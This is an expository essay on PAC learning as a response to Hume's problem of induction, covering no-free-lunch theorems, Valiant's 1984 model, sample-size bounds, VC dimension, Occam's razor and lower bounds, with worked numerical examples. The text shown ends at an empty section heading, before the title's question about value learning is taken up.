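# Probably approximately correct learning as a relaxation of the problem of induction, and whether value learning can be relaxed the same way

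## The problem of induction and the promise PAC learning makes instead

Probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, is a mathematical theory of how many examples a learner needs before it can rely on a general rule. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded it in 1984, and it became one of the foundations of machine learning theory. For example, a bank may have records showing which past borrowers defaulted and want a rule to predict which new borrowers will default. No finite set of records can establish such a rule with certainty, so Valiant asked only for a rule that is very likely to be nearly right. He also let the learner limit in advance the rules it would consider.

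Valiant's proposal responds to a difficulty much older than computers, which philosophers call the problem of induction. A newer, related problem arises in value learning, the attempt to infer what a person wants from evidence such as behaviour or stated preferences. In both cases, finite evidence fits many answers, but it is far from obvious how much of Valiant's approach carries over to value learning.

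### Hume's question

David Hume raised the problem of induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748. His example was bread, which has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a version with ravens. If someone samples 500 ravens and every one is black, what grounds, even probabilistic ones, does that give for expecting the 501st to be black?

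Hume argued that no reasoning could justify the step from 500 observed ravens to the next one. As Henderson reconstructs the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, that step depends on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume recognised only two kinds of argument that could support this principle, demonstrative and probable. A demonstrative argument fails because it establishes only things whose denial is a contradiction, and nature could change its course without contradiction. A probable argument would be circular, because all reasoning from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past. Hume accepted that people make such inferences, and attributed them to custom, a habit of mind that repetition produces.

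A bigger sample does not help here. Five million black ravens leave the argument where 500 left it.

One reply to the problem of induction is to stop demanding certainty at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a tradition that does this, which began with Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. Suppose an ornithologist conjectures "all ravens are black" after seeing the first black raven and keeps the conjecture until a raven of another colour turns up. Whatever the observations are, the ornithologist eventually settles on the right answer to whether all the ravens observed are black. A sceptic who never generalises does worse, because if all the ravens are black, the sceptic never answers the question. But the next raven could always be white, so the ornithologist can never be sure the conjecture is right. PAC learning relaxes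 a different demand: it can specify how much evidence is enough before any comes in, because it tolerates some mistakes.

### Eight breakfasts

Machine learning has an exact counterpart to Hume's claim, though it concerns success rates rather than reasons. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Every morning a person predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method must fix a guess for each of the seven possible records of earlier bowls (none yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT, NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

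The table shows how two of them do on all eight histories. Both guess T on the first day. After that, one predicts that each bowl will match the previous day's, and the other predicts that it will differ. Each entry is the share of the three predictions that are wrong.

| History | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 2/3 | 0 |
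| TNN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1/3 | 1 |

The two methods do well on different histories, but each column holds one 0, three entries of 1/3, three of 2/3 and one 1. The same is true of all 128 methods. For any given method, each pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, comes from exactly one history, because each morning's guess and whether it hits together determine the bowl. The eight patterns therefore match the eight histories one to one. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three, so the average error is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

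Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same count to classification, the usual setting in machine learning research. Suppose a bowl has three features, each with two values: hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways for tastiness to depend on the features. If a learner has tasted six of the eight kinds, there are four possibilities for the other two. Whatever it guesses, it is wholly right in one possibility, half right in two and wholly wrong in one, so its average accuracy is again 1/2.

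Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and two papers from the 1990s made them well known. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared pairs of algorithms by their error on cases outside the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, as many possible rules favour the first as favour the second, at least when the score counts right and wrong answers. Cross-validation, for example, is the standard practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the best. In Wolpert's most striking comparison, it does no better over all possible rules than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

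Averaging over the eight histories treats them as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. It means that after two tasty bowls, the histories TTT and TTN are still equally likely, so the past contains no information about the third day. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result: if all distributions are treated equally, learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the uniform average as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, one that nobody has justified. Schaffer's law met the same objection early on. According to *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, the law is true, but its way of adding up performance matters only in a uniformly random universe.

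So the theorems show that a method's success has to come from a match between the method and the world, not that "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" are equally good methods for the world people live in. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this geometrically. How well an algorithm generalises is an inner product of two vectors (a measure of how far they point the same way). One vector represents the algorithm and the other the actual distribution of rules, and each has an entry for every possible rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a plainer statement, that no method using only data succeeds everywhere. Every method favours some rules over others, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. PAC learning builds this part of the no-free-lunch results in from the start, by requiring the learner's bias to be explicit.

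### The definition

A few terms come first, with the bank as the example. A case is one borrower, described by a credit history. The target is the true rule that labels the cases, here the function f that gives 1 for a borrower who will default and 0 for one who will not. The bank does not know f. It does have a hypothesis class H, the set of rules it is willing to consider, which is usually a tiny part of all the rules there could be. Borrowers arrive at random according to some distribution D, which the bank need not know either. If the bank settles on a rule g, the error of g is the probability that g and f disagree on a newly drawn borrower:

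error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Error in this sense weights each case by how often it occurs, so a rule that misjudges a thousand rare kinds of borrower can have a smaller error than one that misjudges a single common kind.

PAC learning uses two parameters to set how much imperfection is acceptable. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest acceptable error. The confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable probability, over the draw of the sample, that the learner's error exceeds ε.

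A class H is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm that, given at least m(ε, δ) independent cases drawn from a distribution D and labeled by a target f in H, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a rule whose error is at most ε. The same algorithm and the same finite-valued function m must work for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every f in H and every D.

Most of the guarantee's meaning comes from the order of its "for every" clauses. The learner first chooses ε and δ, which alone determine the sample size. The target and distribution are chosen afterwards and may be the worst possible for this learner, so the same sample size has to be enough for every target and distribution.

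The requirement would be far weaker if the sample size could depend on the target and the distribution. If the possible cases can be put in a numbered list, a learner could then succeed by memorising the cases it has seen and answering "no" to everything else. Its error shrinks towards zero under any single distribution, because unseen cases become rarer among the new arrivals. But nobody could say beforehand how many examples it would need. Spreading the distribution's weight over ten times as many cases makes that number about ten times as large, and there is no limit to how far the weight can spread. The PAC definition rules out this kind of success because it requires a sample size that can be known before the first example arrives.

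The probability 1 − δ applies to the whole procedure of drawing a sample and learning from it. With δ = 0.01, over many repetitions, at most one sample in a hundred would lead the learner to a rule with error above ε. The definition does not give the probability that the rule learned from one particular sample has error within ε.

A learner also cannot, in general, set ε or δ to zero. Aaronson notes that no finite number of examples would be enough, and he traces the theory's name to this fact. A case that turns up once in a million draws will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand, so the learned rule may be wrong about it. A random sample can also be very unrepresentative, for instance if the same borrower is drawn over and over.

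Suppose the 500 ravens were independent random draws from one population. If more than 1 percent of that population were some other colour, the probability of drawing 500 black birds in a row would be below 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. This bound concerns the make-up of the population, so the 501st bird may still be white.

### Valiant's paper of 1984

Valiant (1984) introduced the theory in a somewhat different form in *A Theory of the Learnable*. He set out to find a precise model of learning and then its limits, as the theory of computability had done for calculation. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquires it by any means other than explicit programming. He represented the concepts to be learned as logical formulas over t yes-or-no properties.

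His learner gets information by calling two routines. EXAMPLES returns a positive example of the concept, drawn at random according to how often such examples occur in nature. ORACLE takes a description that the learner has made up and returns whether it fits the concept. A human expert or a database of past observations could serve as the oracle.

Valiant chose the pair so that the task would be neither too hard nor too easy. With ORACLE alone, the learner would have to search through exponentially many combinations of properties when a concept is true of only one. A teacher free to choose the sequence of examples could simply program the learner, using the sequence as a code to spell out the program bit by bit.

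Valiant's definition of "learnable" uses one parameter, h, where the modern definition uses two, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner must produce a program that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples, so 1/h serves as both ε and δ. Valiant remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise, but he used one to keep the results simple to state. His definition also allows only one-sided errors, meaning that the program may fail to recognise things that belong to the concept but never accepts anything outside it. He allowed that other classes might call for errors in both directions.

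Finally, the algorithm must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps can grow no faster than a fixed power of h, t and the size of the formula. This excludes brute force, since 100 properties allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Many later textbooks treat the number of examples and the computing time separately, and the definition above covers only the number of examples.

Valiant illustrates the probability at the core of his proofs with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. Someone wants to know what types of marble it contains. If every marble is a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if there are only S types, in unknown and possibly very unequal proportions, the aim is to draw a sample in which the missing types make up less than 1 percent of the marbles in the urn.

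Call a draw a success if it turns up a type not seen before. There can be at most S successes, because there are only S types. Now imagine that the sample has failed, and the types still missing at the end make up 1 percent of the urn or more. Then they made up at least that much at every earlier moment too, so each draw had at least a 1 percent chance of success, and still there were fewer than S successes. With enough draws such a run of bad luck becomes very improbable. Valiant writes L(h, S) for the smallest number of draws that pushes its probability below 1/h when each draw succeeds with probability at least 1/h, and he proves that

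L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h).

For five types and h = 100, the bound is 200 × (5 + 4.605), or about 1,921 draws. After that many draws, we can be more than 99 percent confident that the types drawn make up at least 99 percent of the urn, whatever the proportions. The bound is higher than necessary, since a direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 1,160. The formula doesn't depend on the number of marbles, but it does depend on the number of types, S, so the person drawing has to know S, or at least an upper limit on it, before starting.

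Valiant proved three classes of formulas learnable, and he used this bound for the two whose learners draw random examples.

The first consists of formulas that join any number of clauses by "and", where each clause offers at most k alternatives joined by "or" (k-CNF, for conjunctive normal form). An invented rule for elephants would be "has a trunk, and is grey or muddy", with k = 2. The algorithm starts with every possible clause of up to k alternatives, and these contradict one another, so nothing satisfies them all. It then calls EXAMPLES to get descriptions of elephants and deletes every clause that a description does not make true. A brown, muddy elephant, for instance, removes the clause "is grey". The clauses of the true rule hold for every elephant, so they are never deleted. The learned rule is therefore always at least as strict as the true one, and its only possible error is to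 reject a real elephant. Whenever the current rule wrongly rejects a new elephant, the algorithm deletes at least one clause. The number of clauses is limited, as the number of marble types was, so the urn argument bounds the number of examples. The algorithm does not need ORACLE. Valiant pictured a robot that has found such a rule and teaches it to other robots simply by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

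The formulas in the second class reverse this structure. Each formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a set of properties joined by "and", with no property negated (monotone disjunctive normal form, or monotone DNF). The learner needs both routines for this class. When EXAMPLES produces a case that the current rule does not cover, the learner tries dropping the case's properties one at a time, and each time calls ORACLE to check whether the remaining properties still guarantee membership. The properties left at the end become a new alternative in the rule.

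The third class allows "and" and "or" in any nesting, provided each property occurs only once in the formula. The learner recovers the formula exactly and uses no random examples, but it has to ask more elaborate questions of more powerful oracles. Valiant did not claim that such oracles are reasonable to assume.

He saw the probabilistic notion of success as the main technical discovery. Older approaches, as he described them, treated learning as "inducing" a general rule from information that is insufficient for a reliable deduction. In his scheme, the learner's conclusion does follow reliably because it is weaker. This weakening is needed even for very simple concepts, because a polynomial number of positive examples is not always enough to identify exactly a formula that only joins a few properties with "and".

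### Four concessions

In the modern form of the theory, the learner gives up four things in exchange for a sample size it can calculate.

1. Some error. The learned rule may disagree with the target on a fraction ε of cases. This covers the details too rare to show up in a finite sample.

2. Some chance of failure. With probability up to δ the sample is misleading, and then the learned rule may be worse than ε by any amount. Nothing in the guarantee alerts the learner when this has happened.

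3. A restricted class. The target must lie in a hypothesis class that the learner fixed before it saw the data. In the breakfast example any of the eight histories could occur, and no method beat a coin on average. In the urn the ceiling on the number of types plays the part of the restriction.

4. Future cases drawn like past ones. The examples come independently from one distribution, and the cases on which the rule will be judged come from that same distribution. The distribution can be anything, and the learner need not know it, but it must not change. Whether this assumption slips Hume's principle back in is a matter of dispute. Valiant accepted what it implies: teacher and learner need to agree only on what he called natural inputs, and on unnatural ones the behaviour of the learned program is irrelevant.

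## Calculating how many examples are enough

Given the four concessions, a short calculation gives the sample size. Suppose the bank has a list of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate rules for predicting default, and the true rule is on the list. The bank wants an error of at most 5 percent (ε = 0.05) and accepts a 1 percent chance of failure (δ = 0.01). The learner checks the candidates against the bank's records and returns any rule that is consistent with the sample, meaning that it gets every record right. At least one such rule exists because the true rule is on the list.

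### A finite list of rules

A rule is bad if its error is above ε. The learner can fail only if some bad rule gets every record right by luck.

A single bad rule agrees with the target on a randomly drawn borrower with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees on all m independently drawn borrowers with probability below (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.05 and 100 records, that bound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But the list may hold a million bad rules. If all of them had errors just above 5 percent, about 5,900 on average would agree with the target on all 100 records, and the learner might return any one of them.

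So the next step is to add over all the bad rules. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. Mathematicians call this the union bound. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class, so the probability that any of them survives is below |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Setting that to at most δ and solving for m gives

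m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

For the bank, ln(2²⁰/0.01) is about 18.47, and 20 × 18.47 is about 369.4, so 370 records are enough. With that many records, the chance that one particular bad rule survives is about six in a billion. Multiplying by the roughly one million possible rules shows that the chance of any bad rule surviving is at most about 0.006, which is below the 0.01 limit.

In *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, Ngo (2011) calls this result Valiant's theorem. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) credit it to an earlier paper of their own and to Vladimir Vapnik, who began working on pattern recognition before Valiant's paper.

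The table shows what happens when the bank changes its demands.

| Rules in H | ε | δ | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 370 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.025 | 0.01 | 739 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 18,469 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 554 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 647 |

Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed, because a rule that errs half as often takes twice as many examples to expose. Lowering δ requires relatively few extra examples. When ε is 0.05, each further example multiplies the bad rules' chance of survival by at most 0.95, so about 46 more make failure ten times less likely, whatever δ was before. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only 184 more. Enlarging the class also requires few extra examples, for the same reason, and going from a million rules to a million million takes 277 more.

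But m grows without limit, in proportion to 1/ε as ε approaches zero and to ln(1/δ) as δ approaches zero. Blumer and colleagues also give lower bounds that grow without limit, so a better proof could not remove this growth.

In practice, a bank has a fixed number of records, m, so Ngo also solves the formula for the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, a consistent rule's error is at most (1/m) ln(|H|/δ). With 1,000 records and the same list of rules, this bound is about 1.8 percent.

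The logarithm makes some enormous classes manageable. Suppose each borrower has 100 yes-or-no properties, and a rule is a list of requirements joined by "and", such as "has missed a payment, and does not own a home". A rule can require each property, forbid it or ignore it, so there are at most 3¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The formula shows that 2,290 examples are enough. No computer could check that many rules one by one, but Valiant's method quickly finds a consistent rule by deleting requirements that a positive example breaks.

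### Learning a rectangle

Many natural classes are infinite. Blumer and colleagues use the example of "medium build", which they define for men as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The learner knows that the concept is some such rectangle, but has to find its edges from a sample of men labelled as medium build or not. In the lecture slides *A "Toy" ML Problem*, the learners are aliens, and the teacher may label examples for them but not describe the concept.

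An edge can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, so there are infinitely many rectangles and ln|H| is infinite. Rounding the measurements makes the number of rectangles finite. With 1,000 possible values on each axis there are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ rectangles, and the formula gives 618 examples. With a million values on each axis it gives 1,170. This works, but it is odd that more precise measurements should make the concept look harder to learn.

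Blumer and colleagues avoid counting. Their learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, or predicts "no" for everyone if there are none. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner can only err by rejecting men who fall inside the true rectangle but outside its own.

We can bound that gap by sweeping a vertical line rightward from the left edge of the true rectangle until the strip behind it has a probability of ε/4, then doing the same from the right, top and bottom. (If the whole rectangle has a probability below ε, there is nothing to prove, because even rejecting everyone would be accurate enough.) If the sample contains at least one man in each strip, the learner's rectangle must reach into all four strips, so the part it misses on each side lies within that side's strip and has a probability of at most ε/4. The total error is then at most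 ε.

The learner can therefore fail only if the sample misses a strip entirely. For a given strip this has probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, and for any of the four at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m, which is no more than 4e^(−εm/4). This is at most δ when

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, m is 480, no matter how precise the measurements are. The same argument applies to boxes in n dimensions, which have 2n faces, and gives m = (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ). A bank that used ten numerical measurements, each with an upper and a lower limit, would need 3,041 examples.

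### The VC dimension

The strip argument depends on the shape of rectangles, and Blumer and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to extend it even to circles or tilted rectangles. Their general method measures how flexible a class is, using a quantity that Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced.

A class H shatters a set of cases if its rules can label those cases in every possible way. A set of k cases can be labeled "yes" or "no" in 2^k ways, and H must contain a rule for each. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

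Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. Three points are too many, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

Axis-parallel rectangles have VC dimension 4. If four points lie at the midpoints of an axis-parallel square's sides, then for any subset of them, some rectangle contains that subset and excludes the other points. Not every set of four works (four points in a row do not), but the definition requires only one. No set of five works. Given any five points, we can pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point. These are at most four distinct points, and any rectangle that contains them contains all five, so no rectangle can contain them and exclude the rest.

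Shattering connects the theory to the no-free-lunch results. On a set that H shatters, the restriction to H rules out no labelling, so the labels of some cases carry no information about the rest. The restriction starts to matter once the sample is larger than the VC dimension. A class of VC dimension d can label m cases in at most (em/d)^d ways when m is at least d, which grows far more slowly than 2^m. A hundred points have about 10³⁰ possible labellings, but axis-parallel rectangles can produce at most about four million of them.

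Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, given a mild technical condition that nearly all classes in machine learning meet. They also gave a sample size. If the VC dimension is d, any learner that returns a consistent rule from the class achieves ε and δ with

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

For a finite class, the VC dimension d is at most log₂|H|, and counting the rules often gives a slightly better answer with less work. For some finite classes, though, counting greatly overestimates the number of examples needed. A credit-scoring rule, for example, adds up points for each property a borrower has and rejects anyone whose total passes a threshold. With n yes-or-no properties there are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) such rules, so for 1,000 properties the counting formula gives more than 6.9 million examples at the usual ε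 and δ. The VC dimension is at most n + 1, so the general formula gives about 1.3 million.

### Why the general formula costs ten times as much

For rectangles, d is 4, and the general formula gives 5,135 examples, compared with 480 from the strip argument. The difference comes from how the general proof handles an infinite class.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of m cases, drawn after the first. A bad rule that made no mistakes on the first sample will probably make about εm or more on the second, and the probability that it makes at least εm/2 is above one half. The probability that some bad rule makes no mistakes on the first sample is therefore at most twice the probability that some rule makes none on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second.

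Now hold the 2m cases fixed and shuffle them at random between the two halves. This is legitimate because all of them came independently from the same distribution. If a rule is wrong about k of the cases, all k land in the second half with probability at most 2^(−k), and the lopsided event needs k to be at least εm/2. Two rules that label the 2m cases identically make the same mistakes, so the union bound needs one term for each labelling, not one for each rule, and there are at most (2em/d)^d labellings. The probability of failure is then at most

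2 × (2em/d)^d × 2^(−εm/2).

The number of terms is now finite but still huge. Setting this expression to 0.01 for rectangles gives m of about 2,150, and the proof then adds up about 7 × 10¹³ labellings. The strip argument added up only four strips, which accounts for the increase from 480 to 2,150. The rest of the increase, from 2,150 to 5,135, comes from a looser bound that Blumer and colleagues accepted to get a formula with m alone on one side.

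The larger figure, 5,135, is more general. It holds for any learner that returns a consistent rectangle, even one that always draws the loosest, and for every other class of VC dimension 4, whereas 480 holds only for the learner that draws the tightest rectangle. Both figures are upper bounds, not the number of examples a learner really needs. Later work removed the factor log(1/ε) from the general bound by using a cleverer learner than an arbitrary consistent one.

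### Short rules and Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the maxim that, other things being equal, one should prefer the simpler explanation. The finite-class formula offers a version of it. If a class has 2²⁰ rules, 20 bits are enough to give each one its own number, and in general a class of 2^b rules needs descriptions of b bits. Putting 2^b into the formula gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

At ε = 0.05, each additional bit requires about 14 more examples, so limiting the length of rules can greatly reduce the number needed. Of the 5 × 10⁴⁷ "and" rules over 100 properties, only about 2.5 billion mention five properties or fewer. If the target is one of these shorter rules, and the learner returns a consistent rule that also mentions five properties or fewer, 525 examples are enough instead of 2,290.

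*Occam's Razor*, a chapter of Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, describes such learning as compression. Suppose a sample has 10,000 cases, each labelled yes or no, so that the labels take up 10,000 bits. If a learner finds a consistent 500-bit rule, anyone who has the rule and the unlabelled cases can reconstruct all the labels, so the rule has compressed 10,000 bits into 500. The formula puts the rule's error at no more than about 3.5 percent, with 99 percent confidence, provided the bank fixed the code and the 500-bit limit beforehand. A 10,000-bit rule gets a bound of about 69 percent, which is higher than the error rate of a coin flip. A table that stores the sample is longer still, because it has to record the cases as well as the labels, and it makes no predictions about new cases.

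The general theorem allows the rule to grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. The textbook defines an Occam algorithm as one that always returns a consistent rule of at most (n·s)^α m^β bits, where n is the length of a case's description, s is the length of the target's shortest description, m is the number of examples, and α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1 are constants. Every efficient Occam algorithm is an efficient PAC learner. Because β < 1, the rule compresses the labels once m is large. The number of examples needed includes a term raised to the power 1/(1 − β), so it grows sharply as β approaches 1 and the rule becomes nearly as long as the data.

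The rule need not be the shortest possible, which helps because the shortest is often very hard to find. The same four researchers had shown in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a nearly minimal consistent rule is enough, if the learner can find it in polynomial time. Their 1989 paper gives the example of a concept made up of several rectangles. Finding the fewest rectangles that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But a greedy learner can repeatedly choose the rectangle that covers the most remaining positive examples and no negative ones. If s rectangles are enough to cover p positive examples, the greedy learner uses at most s ln p + 1, which is short enough for the theorem. The class of all such unions has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size works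 for every target in it. The sample size depends on s, and the learner needs a limit on s to know it in advance.

Blumer and colleagues left open whether learning also implies compression. Board and Pitt proved in 1990 that it does for classes in which any rule plus a list of exceptions is also a rule in the class, but the length of the rule in their construction depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

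*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common idea that these theorems explain or prove Occam's razor. The proof uses only the number of rules on the list, so a million programs of a thousand pages each, chosen before seeing the data, would need the same 370 examples as a million one-line rules. The bank could also give any rule, however convoluted, a one-bit name in its private code, and a different bank could give that rule a very long one. The theorems therefore require fewer examples when a learner commits in advance to few possibilities, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) examines whether this justifies preferring simple ones.

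## Finding what remains impossible

All the sample sizes so far are upper bounds, so a better learner might need far fewer examples, or might learn classes that the formulas do not cover. A lower bound settles these questions for every possible learner. To prove one, we construct a situation in which the sample lacks information that any learner would need.

### A rare kind of borrower

Suppose the bank has only two candidate rules left. They agree about ordinary borrowers but disagree about one rare kind, such as people who have changed their name twice. Blumer and colleagues use a distribution with just these two cases. The rare kind has probability ε or slightly more, and the ordinary kind has the remaining probability.

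If every borrower in the sample is ordinary, both rules fit perfectly. The learner sees the same sample whichever rule is true, so it returns the same answer, and under one of the two rules that answer is wrong about the rare kind. Its error is then above ε. The probability of drawing m ordinary borrowers in a row is about (1 − ε)^m, and as long as this exceeds δ, the learner breaks its promise for one of the two targets. It therefore needs at least ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) examples, which is always more than the simpler expression

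((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the simpler expression gives 88 examples and the exact one gives 90. Ninety are also enough for two rules, because by then the wrong rule has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving. A learner that flips a coin about the kind it has not seen can halve its chance of failure, which reduces the number of examples needed by about 14 but does not change how that number grows.

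This argument applies to almost every class, because it requires only two rules that agree on one case and disagree on another. The exceptions are a class with a single rule, which requires no examples, and a class of two rules that disagree on every case, for which one example is enough.

### Points that carry no information about each other

The rare borrower explains the δ term in the sample size. The sample size also depends on the size of the class, because of shattering. If the class shatters d points, each point can be given probability 1/d, and the target can be any of the 2^d labellings.

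After m examples the learner has seen at most m of the points. As with the untasted kinds of oatmeal, whatever it predicts about an unseen point is right in exactly half of the labellings that fit the sample. Averaged over all targets, the error is at least half the share of unseen points:

average error ≥ (d − m)/(2d).

Some target must be at least as bad as the average. But a learner that keeps the PAC promise has an average error of at most ε(1 − δ) + δ on every target, since its error is at most ε on good samples and at most 1 on bad ones. Putting the two together gives

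m ≥ d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)).

At the usual ε and δ this is 0.881d, so the learner must draw nearly as many examples as there are shattered points. The average error over all targets is (d − m)/(2d), so the difficulty doesn't come from a single unusual target.

### Combining the two arguments

The bound just derived never rises above d, however small ε becomes, whereas the upper bounds grow at least in proportion to d/ε. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, closed most of this gap by making the shattered points rare. They proved that any learner needs

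m ≥ (d − 1)/(32ε)

examples for a class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, if ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100.

Their distribution puts probability 1 − 8ε on one of the d shattered points and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Most draws land on the common point and give the learner no information about the rare ones. With (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, only (d − 1)/4 draws are expected to land on rare points. Seeing more than half of the rare points would take about twice that many, and a standard bound puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−1/12), or about 0.92. So in at least 7.9 percent of samples, half or more of the rare points are missing.

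In those samples the missing points have a combined probability of at least 4ε, and the learner is wrong about half of them on average over the targets, so its average error is at least 2ε. It can keep its error to at most 8ε by always getting the common point right. An error that averages at least 2ε and never exceeds 8ε must be above ε more than one time in seven, since otherwise its average would be below 1/7 × 8ε + 6/7 × ε = 2ε. One seventh of 7.9 percent is about 1.1 percent, so for some target the learner fails with probability greater than δ.

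The odd-looking conditions also come from the proof. It uses 8ε as a probability, so ε can be at most 1/8, and δ must be less than the final 1.1 percent. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to find the best constants. At ε = 0.05 their formula gives 0.625(d − 1), which is less than the 0.881d from the cruder argument, and it gives the stronger bound only when ε is below about 3.4 percent. At ε = 0.001 it gives about 31d, while the cruder argument still gives less than d. Their bound applies even to a learner that has unlimited computing power or may return rules from outside the class.

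### An arbitrary rule over thirty attributes

Suppose the bank records 30 yes-or-no attributes for each borrower and assumes nothing about the rule for default. There are then 2³⁰ kinds of borrower, about 1.07 billion. The class contains every way of labelling them, so it shatters the whole set and d = 2³⁰. The formula from Ehrenfeucht and colleagues shows that the bank needs at least 671 million examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

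The true requirement is higher than the cruder bound of 946 million, which treats every draw as a new kind of borrower. Random draws repeat, and after m of them the unseen share of kinds is (1 − 1/d)^m on average. Accounting for repeats raises the minimum to about 2.3 billion draws, by which point the bank has seen 88 percent of all kinds and has only built a lookup table, without generalising to the rest.

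The table compares arbitrary rules with the "and" rules from the previous section.

| Attributes | Arbitrary rule: at least | "And" rule: enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 | 312 |
| 20 | 655,360 | 532 |
| 30 | 671 million | 752 |
| 40 | 687 billion | 971 |

Each further attribute doubles the minimum for arbitrary rules and adds about 22 examples for "and" rules.

If a class has infinite VC dimension, no finite number of examples is enough. For any sample size, the class shatters a set so large that the lower bound on the number of examples needed exceeds that size. Convex polygons in the plane are such a class, because for any finite set of points on a circle, a polygon with its corners at some of the points contains those and excludes the rest.

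Blumer and colleagues point out a sharp divide between learnable and unlearnable classes. A class with finite VC dimension needs a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than 1/ε as ε shrinks, so no learnable class needs a number exponential in 1/ε.

### Which concessions do the work

Accepting a rule that is only probably and approximately correct, as Valiant does, is not enough to make learning practical when the class of possible rules is unrestricted. If the bank with 30 attributes and no restriction on its rules accepted an error of 25 percent and a 10 percent chance of failure, it would still need at least 376 million examples, by the shattering argument. The tolerance for error covers only rare cases, and the tolerance for failure covers only misleading samples. With an unrestricted class, most of the cases the bank will meet are unseen, and even a perfectly typical sample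 leaves their labels open.

Restricting the class, which the name doesn't mention, is not enough on its own either. The bank with two candidate rules has restricted its class almost as far as possible, but it still cannot set ε or δ to zero, because a sample of any size may miss the rare borrower. If the bank knew that every kind of borrower made up at least one in a million, it could set ε to zero but would still need δ above zero, and PAC learning does not assume such knowledge of the distribution.

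So a learner must be allowed to err on rare cases and fail on unlucky samples, and it needs a restricted hypothesis class to succeed otherwise. Both concessions are necessary even if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, because every lower bound above holds under that assumption.

### Closing the gap between needed and enough

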